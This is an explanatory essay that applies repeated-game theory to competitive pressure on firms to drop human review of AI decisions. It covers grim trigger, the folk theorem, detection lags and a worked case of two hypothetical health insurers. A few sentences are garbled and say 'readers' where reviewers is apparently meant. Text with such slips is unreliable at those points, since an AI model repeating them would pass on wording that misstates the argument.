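# Repeated interaction and restraint in competitive delegation to AI

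## Delegation to AI as a repeated game

In competitive delegation to AI, firms or states let AI systems make or carry out decisions that people used to make or check, with less human oversight than they would otherwise want, because their rivals are doing the same. Restraint means keeping human oversight, or a slower pace, despite a disadvantage that rivals could avoid. Defection means dropping restraint to gain on rivals who keep it. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central result about repeated games, in which the same rivals meet again and again, is that they can sometimes hold each other to restraint without a court or regulator to enforce it.

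Two competing lenders might each use an AI system to approve or refuse loan applications, with staff reviewing every decision before the customer hears of it. The review costs wages and takes a day or two. A lender that stops reviewing while the other continues can answer within seconds, charge a little less and win customers. If the other has already stopped, the lender is losing customers and has reason to stop as well. Both therefore stop, their prices fall to match, and neither gains customers from the other. Both also now bear the bad loans and lawsuits that staff used to prevent, so each would have done better if both had kept reviewing.

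In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect most of the economy to face this choice. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that companies with strict human oversight fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Delegation removes the need for that work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Such steps could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence, even if none of them looks like a seizure of power.

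This argument rests on incentives, and the record so far does not show the shift it predicts. The same authors note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Still, if they are even partly right, restraint has value beyond preventing bad loans. They also write that those who give in to the pressure to cut human involvement will eventually displace those who resist it. That happens if nobody responds when a rival defects. The theory of repeated games examines whether rivals can respond in a way that makes defection unprofitable.

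Much of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear, however, would fall on people outside the firms, and rivals will police each other only to the extent that they themselves lose when restraint collapses. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described responsible development as a collective action problem between companies, in which each does what suits it and all end up worse off. Their description depends on companies preferring a level of risk closer to what is best for society, as they believed many do. A lender that never pays for its AI system's mistakes has no profit motive for that preference, and two such lenders could cooperate to get rid of the readers.

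### The stage game

Where the firms do suffer from the collapse, their situation has the form of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A single round of the game, the stage game, has four payoffs:

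- T, the temptation, goes to a firm that defects while its rival keeps restraint.
- R, the reward, goes to each firm when both keep restraint.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a firm that keeps restraint while its rival defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual example values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in arbitrary units of profit. The table lists the firm's own payoff first and its rival's second.

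| | Rival keeps restraint | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the firm gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If the rival defects, the firm gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. Defecting gives the higher payoff either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Neither side needs to guess the other's intentions or know the other's payoffs to see that defecting is better for itself.

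Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5). Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that this condition is meant to prevent two players who take turns exploiting each other from earning more than two who always cooperate.

Not every decision about oversight fits the table. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of moving first may be weak in AI, and that late movers in other markets have often done better. If a firm earns less by dropping its checks while its rival keeps them than it would if both kept them, then T is below R and mutual restraint is already an equilibrium of a single round. The firms still need to trust each other, because one that expects its rival to defect may defect out of fear, but this is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma.

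### Repetition and the threshold

Lenders set their level of oversight each year, and each can see roughly what the other did. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. He added that people who would otherwise deal only once can create such opportunities by dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones.

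The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next round counts as 90 today. δ can also be read as the probability that there will be a next round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is nearly the same. On that reading, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and one with δ = 0.5 lasts two. The effective discount factor is the product of a player's patience, the chance of continuing, and the factor by which the stakes grow each round. Game theorists call the influence of expected later rounds on present behaviour the shadow of the future.

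Suppose both firms play grim trigger, meaning each shows restraint until either one defects and then defects forever. A firm facing such a rival can compare two streams of profit.

Restraint yields R in every round. Let V be the discounted total. The rounds after the first yield the same stream one round later, so they are worth δV now. Therefore V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1 − δ).

A firm that defects receives T in that round. Its rival defects in every round after that, so the firm's best reply is to keep defecting, and it receives P in each of those rounds. Its total is T + δP/(1 − δ).

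Restraint is at least as good as defection when:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ):

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

Gather the terms in δ on one side:

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R

Divide by (T − P), which is positive:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5, so the firm restrains itself. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so the firm defects. The option of defecting later doesn't change either result, because the firm faces the same choice in every round until someone defects.

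The formula also shows which features of a market matter. Askell and colleagues list five things that help AI companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not, small gains for one that exploits the others, and large shared losses when everyone defects. Three of these lower the threshold directly, as a high R, a low T and a low P. If mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because the threat of a race is a weaker deterrent when a race does rivals less harm. S, the loss to a firm that holds back alone, does not appear in the formula. It matters for trust, since a firm that doubts its rival has to consider how much it would lose by being wrong, but it does not affect whether two firms that already trust each other should keep cooperating.

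A threat only deters if the other side believes it. In 1965, Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing after any history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. In the lecture notes *Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) checks grim trigger by dividing histories into two kinds. Where nobody has defected, the calculation above applies. (Ray's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also give a threshold of one half.) Where somebody has defected, both players now defect in every round. Each is replying as well as it can to the other, so neither would gain by abandoning the punishment. Tit for tat, the better-known strategy of copying the rival's last move, generally fails this test, because a player who sees a single defection can sometimes do better by letting it pass.

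Grim trigger is unforgiving, but no other strategy can keep both firms restrained in every round when δ is below 0.5. A firm can always secure at least P by defecting, so P in every later round is the worst punishment a rival can inflict, and grim trigger already inflicts it. With these payoffs, two firms could still take turns at restraint if δ is at least 0.25. Each would accept 0 in one round to get 5 in the next, though they would average 2.5 a round instead of 3.

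### The folk theorem

Game theorists in the 1950s widely suspected that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. The idea circulated as folklore, so the result became known as the "folk theorem". *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes this history. Robert Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959, for players who do not discount the future and care only about their average payoff over an endless game. His equilibria could rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

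Real firms discount the future, and the economist James Friedman (1971) allowed for that in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. He showed that if players discount only a little, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the single round does. Players punish a deviation by returning to that equilibrium, as in grim trigger, so the threat is credible. This result is already enough for the lenders, since their single-round equilibrium gives each of them 1 and nobody can push them lower.

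In other games players can push each other lower. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others can hold it down to. This result always holds for two players. Their punishment is gentler than grim trigger in that it ends. After a defection, each player holds the other down for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original path. Anyone who shirks during the punishment restarts it.

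With three or more players, the proof requires another condition, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, the players' payoffs must be able to move independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender. Their counterexample is a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can hurt one without hurting everyone. Commercial rivals' interests are rarely tied that closely. Cooperation in a larger group also requires more patience. When n identical firms sell the same product and agree to keep the price up, each can take the whole market by undercutting slightly, and the agreement survives only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

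The theorem in this form also assumes that there is no known last round and that players see what the others did before they next choose. A detection lag, the time before rivals can observe a defection and respond, lets the defector collect T for longer. Mistakes also lower payoffs. Over a long game, two tit-for-tat players who each occasionally make the wrong move earn the average of the four payoffs, here 2.25 a round instead of 3, however rare the errors.

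The folk theorem shows that many outcomes are possible in equilibrium, but it does not predict which will occur. Defection by both firms in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any discount factor, even 0.99, because a firm that expects its rival always to defect can do no better than defect. Sufficiently patient firms could also sustain an unequal arrangement in which one lender keeps its readers every year and the other keeps them only every second year, since their average payoffs, 1.5 and 4 respectively, both exceed 1. Ray warns that the theory gives no grounds for assuming that the best equilibrium will come about. Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled data from many laboratory experiments, found that cooperation is more common where it can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not lead most people to cooperate. A discount factor above the threshold is therefore necessary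 for full mutual restraint but is a poor predictor of it.

### What might shorten the horizon

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the theory of repeated games helps to explain why cooperation is harder when there are many players, when they interact rarely, when the interaction is likely to break off, when the time horizon is short, and when players are slow to learn what others have done. Competition over AI gives particular reasons to worry that the horizon will be short.

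Fast capability change can make restraint harder to sustain. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the same game repeats each year. If AI systems improve enough between rounds, a rival's future restraint may no longer be worth anything, or a rival that defected may be too far ahead to punish. Growing stakes have the opposite effect because they give later rounds more weight. Doubt about a firm's survival also makes restraint harder to sustain, because it lowers the probability of continuing. A firm that gives itself a 40% chance of lasting another round is below the threshold however patient its owners are.

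Restraint is also harder to sustain when players expect an endgame, a last phase after which nobody can reward or punish present behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when a repeated prisoner's dilemma has a fixed and known final round, the only equilibrium is defection in every round, because cooperation unravels backwards from the end. The same happens without a fixed end if all players can work out a stage after which the chance of continuing will stay too low to support restraint. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that much writing on AI races assumes a finishing line, and they thought the case for one speculative. They considered a perpetual race to stay ahead just as worth analysing, which is much closer to the game that the folk theorem describes. But perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader, and a leader whom nobody can catch has little to fear from punishment.

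Each of the nine cases below strains at least one condition of this argument. They range from games with exactly fixed payoffs and horizons to rivalries in which the players can only guess at both.

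## A worked case: two firms deciding how much human review to keep

In this hypothetical case, in which all the numbers are invented, two health insurers compete to cover the same employers' workers. Each uses an AI system to decide which claims to pay. At the start of every quarter, each insurer chooses whether to have its staff check those decisions before they go out (restraint) or to send them out unchecked (defection).

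The payoffs are still T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, now in millions of dollars of profit a quarter. If only one insurer drops review, it saves wages, settles claims sooner and wins contracts from its rival, so it makes $5 million while the rival makes nothing. If both drop review, premiums fall to match the lower costs. Each insurer then makes $1 million, because it also has to pay for the appeals, lawsuits and disputes with hospitals that its reviewers used to prevent.

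Real insurers face a similar choice. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in which 44% reported using AI to adjudicate claims. Some state laws limit this choice. California passed an act in 2024 that stops health insurers from using AI as the sole means to deny, delay or modify care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Iowa has had a similar rule for prior authorization since July 2026, and Georgia's starts in January 2027, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. The example ignores these laws, but they would not remove the problem entirely. Mello and colleagues describe a worry that human review can be "toothless" because the reviewer often works from a summary that an AI tool wrote, and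 the employer may press for agreement with it. An insurer could therefore keep its reviewers and still lose most of the benefit of human review.

### The effective discount factor

For the insurers, the effective discount factor d is:

d = time discount × probability that both firms are still competing × growth of stakes

Suppose the owners want a return of 12% a year. A dollar of profit one quarter from now is then worth 1/1.12^(1/4) = 0.972 dollars today. Real companies use both higher and lower rates. In the slides *Sticky Discount Rates*, the software company Intuit gives a required return of 15% in 2014, and the packaging company Ball gives a discount rate of 9% in 2015.

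Suppose also that each quarter there is a 95% chance that both firms will still be competing in the next one. Either might fail, merge or leave the market. A 5% risk each quarter adds up to about 19% a year, and a rivalry with that risk lasts 20 quarters on average, which is probably too gloomy for two established insurers. For now the stakes stay constant, so the growth factor is 1. Then:

d = 0.972 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.923

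This is far above the threshold of 0.5 for these payoffs. If the rival plays grim trigger and can respond in the very next quarter, permanent restraint is worth $39.2 million today and defection $17.1 million. Impatience alone would bring d down to 0.5 only if the owners discounted the future at more than 1,200% a year. Doubtful survival alone would do so only if the chance that both firms continue fell to about 51% a quarter. If restraint does break here, ordinary commercial impatience is therefore not the cause.

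### When the rival is slow to notice

One candidate is the assumption that the rival notices at once. Competitors can't see an insurer's internal review. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. Insurers have even less reason to tell competitors, so a rival has to infer the change from lost contracts or suspiciously quick decisions, both of which have innocent explanations.

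Let k be the number of quarters in which the defector collects T before its rival responds. The case of k = 1 is the ordinary one, where the rival responds in the next quarter. With a longer lag, the defector's profits come in two parts. During the lag it earns:

T + dT + ... + d^(k−1)T = T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d)

After that, both firms defect forever, and this is worth d^k × P/(1 − d) today. Restraint is at least as good as defection when:

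R/(1 − d) ≥ T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k × P/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is still 0.5, but the left-hand side now shrinks with every quarter of delay. At d = 0.923, d^8 is 0.529 and d^9 is 0.488, so restraint holds with a lag of eight quarters but not nine.

Economists derived the same condition in work on price fixing. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) asked when firms can keep prices high without agreeing to. In their basic case of two identical firms, the threshold is again one half. If each firm sets its price for k periods at a time, a firm that cheats profits for k periods and the threshold rises to (1/2)^(1/k), which is 0.84 for four periods and 0.917 for eight. The algebra is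 the same for human review, although high prices harm customers and human review mostly protects them.

Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, showed that the folk theorem still holds when players see each other's moves after a fixed delay of any finite length. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extended it to lags of random length. But these theorems require players to be patient enough, and an insurer can't choose how patient to be, because interest rates and the risk of failure fix its d at 0.923. For a firm in that position, the lag can determine whether restraint is sustainable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that lags also matter for firms that adjust their speed continuously, since a delay before rivals can see internal capabilities makes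 slowing down harder to sustain.

Kinateder also gives a case that suggests a partial remedy. Three players have payoffs of T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, so with no delay the threshold is 1/3. If two of them see each other one period late while the third sees both without delay, the threshold rises only to 0.414. It never passes 0.5, however long the lag between the slow pair grows, because the third player starts punishing immediately and from then on the defector earns 2 a period, less than the 3 it gave up. With only two insurers there is no such third player, and the d they need climbs towards 1 as the lag grows. A large hospital group might act as the third player if it noticed the change quickly and steered its patients to the other insurer.

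The eight-quarter limit also assumes that the punishment lasts forever. Firms that eventually forgive can still deter defection if they wait long enough. With these payoffs, two quarters of mutual defection are enough if the rival responds in the next quarter, and six are enough if it takes four quarters to respond. At a lag of eight quarters, the punishment has to last 28 quarters, or seven years. Two management teams seem unlikely to hold out that long when both could earn three times as much by ending the punishment, so the practical limit is probably well below eight quarters. From here on, the lag is mostly four quarters, which would fit insurers that learn about each other when employers renew their contracts each year.

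### Four effects of fast capability change

Rapid AI progress changes several terms of the condition at once, and one of those changes favors restraint. People who expect AI competition to destroy restraint often cite the speed of progress as a reason.

Suppose better AI makes the whole business more valuable, so that all four payoffs grow by 5% a quarter, or about 22% a year. Then d becomes 0.972 × 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.970, and restraint survives a lag of 22 quarters instead of eight. Ivaldi and colleagues obtain the same adjustment for a growing market, but warn that growth also tends to attract new competitors, who make restraint harder. If growth exceeds about 8.3% a quarter, d exceeds 1 and the discounted totals become infinite, so growth that fast can't continue forever in this model. The calculation doesn't cover a boom that everyone expects to end, but the histories of airlines and cartels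 below are relevant to that case.

Capability change may instead raise T alone. As the AI system improves, an insurer that removes its reviewers gains more because it decides faster, saves more in wages, and can handle far more customers than a rival whose staff still read every file. If T doubles to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the requirement becomes d^k ≥ (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 0.778. Since d^3 is 0.788 and d^4 is 0.727, restraint holds with a lag of three quarters but fails with a lag of four. Even if the rival responded in the next quarter, restraint would only just hold at T = 27 and would fail at T = 28.

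If T is 10, the condition 2R > T + S fails, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 10. Two insurers that took turns dropping review would each average 5 a quarter, more than the 3 they each earn when both keep it. Hiring and dismissing reviewers every quarter is unrealistic, but the firms might find a practical equivalent, such as each dropping review in the regions where the other keeps it. Mutual restraint would then no longer be the arrangement they most want to protect.

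Defection can also leave a lasting lead. The grim trigger calculation assumes that the defector falls back to P once its rival responds. Suppose, though, that during the lag the defector has collected data, customers and experience that the rival can't quickly match. It then earns some higher amount P′ in every quarter after detection, and the condition becomes:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P′)

With P′ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.667 and restraint survives a lag of five quarters. With P′ = 2.9, it is 0.952, which is more than d, so restraint fails even if the rival responds in the next quarter. Once P′ reaches R, the right-hand side is 1 and no discount factor below 1 can satisfy the condition, because punishment gives the owners at least as much as cooperation did. This is the most serious of the four effects and the only one that more patient owners could not overcome.

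Ivaldi and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary markets. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can win a price war by selling just below the rival's cost. If its cost advantage exceeds half its profit margin at the high price, it would earn more from the war than from splitting the market equally at that price, so the threat of war doesn't restrain it. The problem is starkest in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two governments that each decide whether to pause AI development or secretly advance, because a late breakout is final and the other side has no later move to punish it with.

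How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose the lag is four quarters and the lead gives the defector P′ = 3, exactly what it earned under restraint, until it wears off and leaves the defector with P = 1. Restraint still pays if the lead wears off within twelve quarters of detection, but not if it takes thirteen. So for "nobody can catch up" to undermine restraint here, the lead has to last about three years. Rivals may also be able to keep the gap from growing. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a technology race in which the leader shares some discoveries with the laggard in return for the laggard's restraint on a more dangerous technology. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume the race still matters. When the rewards of leading are high, this works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

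Finally, capability change may bring the whole game to an end. Suppose that each quarter there is a chance h that a decisive capability arrives, after which nothing the two insurers do to each other matters. One of them might build a system that takes the entire market, or an outsider might replace them both. The future then counts only if no such capability arrives, so d becomes d(1 − h). With a four-quarter lag, restraint requires:

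[0.923 × (1 − h)]^4 ≥ 0.5

The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, so 1 − h must be at least 0.841/0.923 = 0.911. The limit on h is therefore about 8.9% a quarter, or 31% a year. Restraint can withstand a lot of danger at this limit, since somebody who expected a decisive capability within about three years, on average, would still be just inside it. However, the limit depends heavily on the lag, falling from 46% a quarter if the rival responds in the next quarter to 0.7% if it takes eight quarters.

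For each case, the table gives the longest lag at which the firms can sustain restraint. It also gives the highest chance of the interaction ending at which they can still do so when the lag is four quarters.

| Case | Longest lag | Highest chance of an ending, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, P = 1, constant stakes | 8 quarters | 8.9% |
| Stakes grow 5% a quarter | 22 quarters | 13.3% |
| T rises to 10 | 3 quarters | Fails even at 0% |
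| Lasting lead, P′ = 2 | 5 quarters | 2.2% |
| Lasting lead, P′ = 3 | Fails at any lag | Fails even at 0% |
| Stakes grow 5%, T = 10 and P′ = 2 | 4 quarters | 0.3% |

The last row combines three effects, which is probably closer to what people mean by fast capability change. Growth of 5% a quarter only just offsets the doubled temptation and the modest lead, and a 1% annual chance of an ending removes most of the remaining margin.

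### A prize for whoever leads at the end

The limit of 9% assumes that the end of the game is equally good or bad for an insurer whether or not it defected. Ivaldi and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. In their model, one of two firms may hit on an innovation that drives the other out of the market, and each firm is equally likely to do so, whatever it charged before. The winner's prize can be enormous, but it adds the same amount to the value of cooperating and the value of cheating, so it cancels out when the two are compared, leaving only the factor (1 − h).

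For AI this seems too generous. An insurer that has stopped reviewing decisions has money to spend on its system and more customers whose claims can improve it, so it is more likely to be ahead when the decisive capability arrives. Let W be the prize for the leader, and let q be the amount by which defection raises a firm's chance of winning it. While the rival has not yet responded, the defector expects an extra d × h × q × W each quarter. It collects this gain on top of T, so the prize works exactly like a larger temptation. The condition keeps its form, with T replaced by:

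T* = T + d × h × q × W

The equation shows why the prize tightens the limit on h. With the prize, a higher chance of an ending makes today's lead worth more, as well as making the future count for less.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, about eight years of profit under mutual restraint, and that defection raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a prize on a similar scale, with 100 for winning the race and 4 for winning each round. With a four-quarter lag, the highest tolerable chance of an ending falls from 8.9% a quarter to 4.5%, or from 31% a year to 17%. That assumes the rival regains even odds as soon as it responds. If it never regains them, the extra gain continues after detection, and the limit drops to about 2.7% a quarter, or 10% a year.

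One attempt to quantify this for AI companies also finds that the prize matters most. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field when they race, and would take 69 months under a common rule. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. If labs were influenced only by discounting and by counting just their own part of the harm, they would refuse a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the contest for the prize must explain the rest of the gap.

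This supports the point about prizes less firmly than it appears to. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed speed, so the model attributes to the contest whatever the other forces leave unexplained. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous the race is. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two forces, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. The labs also choose their research shares only once and cannot punish each other, so the model measures how strong the temptation is but not whether repeated play could contain it. Still, the discount rate has very little effect in Gan's model, as in the insurers' case.

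### Which assumptions matter

A sizable error in the insurers' discount rate would change little. Restraint holds with a lag of nine quarters at Ball's 9%, and with a lag of eight at Intuit's 15%. The chance that both firms continue matters more. If it falls from 95% a quarter to 90%, the longest lag at which restraint holds drops from eight quarters to five, and at 80% it drops to two. The calculation also assumes that this chance doesn't depend on what the firms do. If an insurer that keeps its reviewers is more likely to fail, defection brings a survival advantage on top of T, which acts like a prize.

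The value of P, the payoff from mutual defection, is more doubtful than either. It is set low on the assumption that the insurers suffer when nobody reviews claims. But Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, even though one study of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, found that nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. Many wrongful denials must therefore save the insurer money at the patient's expense. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, restraint would survive a lag of at most two quarters. If it were more than 3, the insurers would have no reason to protect review, like the lenders that never pay for their AI systems' mistakes.

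The example also assumes that when an insurer finally observes its rival, it sees correctly what the rival did. Suppose instead that the insurers can respond in the next quarter, but that each quarter carries a chance m that one of them mistakes bad luck for defection and starts the punishment. A false alarm ends cooperation, as a decisive capability does, and it changes the condition in the same way, by turning d into d(1 − m). A 5% chance is far too small to make defection worthwhile, but it means that cooperation collapses after 20 quarters on average, even though nobody has cheated, and the value of restraint falls from $39.2 million to about $29.4 million. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to punish just long enough to deter cheating and then return to cooperation. With more than two firms, it also becomes harder to tell who defected, a problem that comes up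 again in the case of companies that use AI.

The derivation also assumes that the firms compare the same payoffs every quarter, apart from steady growth, but real stakes vary. Suppose a state government puts the insurance of all its employees out to tender, raising the stakes to several times their normal level for one quarter. Defecting in that quarter brings an unusually large gain, while the punishment still costs only the usual amount. With a four-quarter lag, restraint survives a quarter with stakes up to 6.9 times the normal level. With an eight-quarter lag, the limit is only 1.75 times, so a single large contract could end restraint. Buyers have used this effect deliberately against suppliers. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among manufacturers. Large, infrequent orders gave each manufacturer more to gain by undercutting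 the others and a longer wait before anyone could retaliate.

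## Laboratory prisoner's dilemmas with known and unknown endings

The two insurers' rivalry could end in any quarter, and neither knew when it would. Suppose instead that both know a public insurer will take over the whole market after ten more quarters. The payoffs are still T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each firm sees the other's last choice before making its next one, and neither discounts the future.

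Backward induction solves such a game from its last round to its first:

- In quarter 10, a defector has no later punishment to fear. Defecting pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms defect.
- In quarter 9, both firms foresee this. Restraint now can't buy restraint in quarter 10, and defection now can't forfeit it. Only the current quarter's profit is at stake, so both defect again.
- In quarter 8, both foresee defection in the two quarters that remain, and the same reasoning applies. It repeats back to quarter 1.

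Each firm earns 10 in total but would have earned 30 if both had shown restraint for all ten quarters. They would show no restraint over a thousand quarters either. The argument requires that both firms be rational and that, in quarter 1, each be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on for about as many layers as there are quarters left.

Each step of the unravelling is also small. If both firms plan to hold back until quarter 10 and then defect, each earns 28, but a firm that defects one quarter earlier earns 30. Unravelling reduces each firm's profit by 20 units, even though each step gains the firm that takes it only 2.

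### Theories of cooperation before a known end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, dropped the assumption that players are certain about each other. Suppose an insurer sees a small chance that its rival will always play tit for tat, perhaps because the rival's founder insists on it. A rival with no such commitment then gains by acting as if it had one, because its first defection would reveal the truth and end the cooperation. Both can cooperate until close to the end, when the reputation is no longer worth more than one last temptation payoff, T.

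A simpler calculation gives an idea of how much doubt is enough. Let the rival play grim trigger through all ten quarters with probability p, and otherwise always defect. An insurer that plays grim trigger earns 30 against the first kind of rival and 9 against the second. One that always defects earns 14 and 10. Restraint is the better choice when:

30p + 9(1 − p) ≥ 14p + 10(1 − p)

This gives p ≥ 1/17, or about 6%. With only four quarters left, p must be at least 20%, and with two it must be 100%. The kind of doubt also matters, because suspecting that the rival is unusually aggressive does not encourage restraint. If each firm becomes certain that the other cares only about profit and reasons perfectly, backward induction applies again.

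Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna instead changed the game played in each round. Their 1985 folk theorem covers games of known length in which a single round has several equilibria and each player does better in some than in others. If such a game is long enough, two players can get average payoffs as close as they like to any that the folk theorem for endless games allows. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but real rivals often have other business with each other. Suppose that after quarter 10 the insurers can merge their fraud databases, which is worth 3 to each if both agree and nothing otherwise. Both agreeing and both refusing are equilibria. If each will agree only after ten quarters of restraint, a firm that defects in quarter 10 gains 2 but loses the 3 from the merger, so neither has a reason to defect even in the last quarter.

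This works only if something valuable remains after the rivalry ends and the injured firm is willing to give up its own payoff of 3 to punish the other. People may not be willing to do that. In their survey of experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one by Fréchette and Yuksel in which a prisoner's dilemma was followed by a final game with two such equilibria. Subjects' choices in the final game depended little on whether they had just cooperated, so they apparently did not use the threat of punishment.

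*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) summarises the economist Roy Radner's proposal that players may be content with a payoff close to the highest available. If both insurers plan restraint for all ten quarters, either can gain at most 2 by departing from the plan, or 0.2 a quarter. Over 100 quarters the gain is 0.02 a quarter, and a firm that ignores differences this small never starts the unravelling. But this requires the firm to average the gain over the whole game. If it averages over only the quarters that remain, the gain rises to 0.5 a quarter with four left and 2 in the last, so the firm may well defect near the end. This tolerance also doesn't help when the last round carries a prize of 100, which is too large to ignore.

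### When players know the last round

In Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new opponent in each game. Few pairs cooperated in the first games. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and neither player cooperated again after the first defection.

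After the students had learned this pattern, the round in which they intended to start defecting fell from an average of 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. It fell in all six groups, but by the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0, and Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would eventually vanish or settle at some level. The experimenters had led students to expect a new person every time, but each student met only the five others in their group, so the data are closer to six independent observations than to 35.

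Selten and Stoecker object that the reputation theory predicts cooperation followed by a late collapse even among beginners. Their students, however, first had to learn to cooperate and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect earlier or later. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five of them, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one in which New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) was 63 in the "easy" version and 87 in the "difficult" one, and the payoff for cooperating against a defector (S) was 22 and 5, respectively. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated.

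| Version | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

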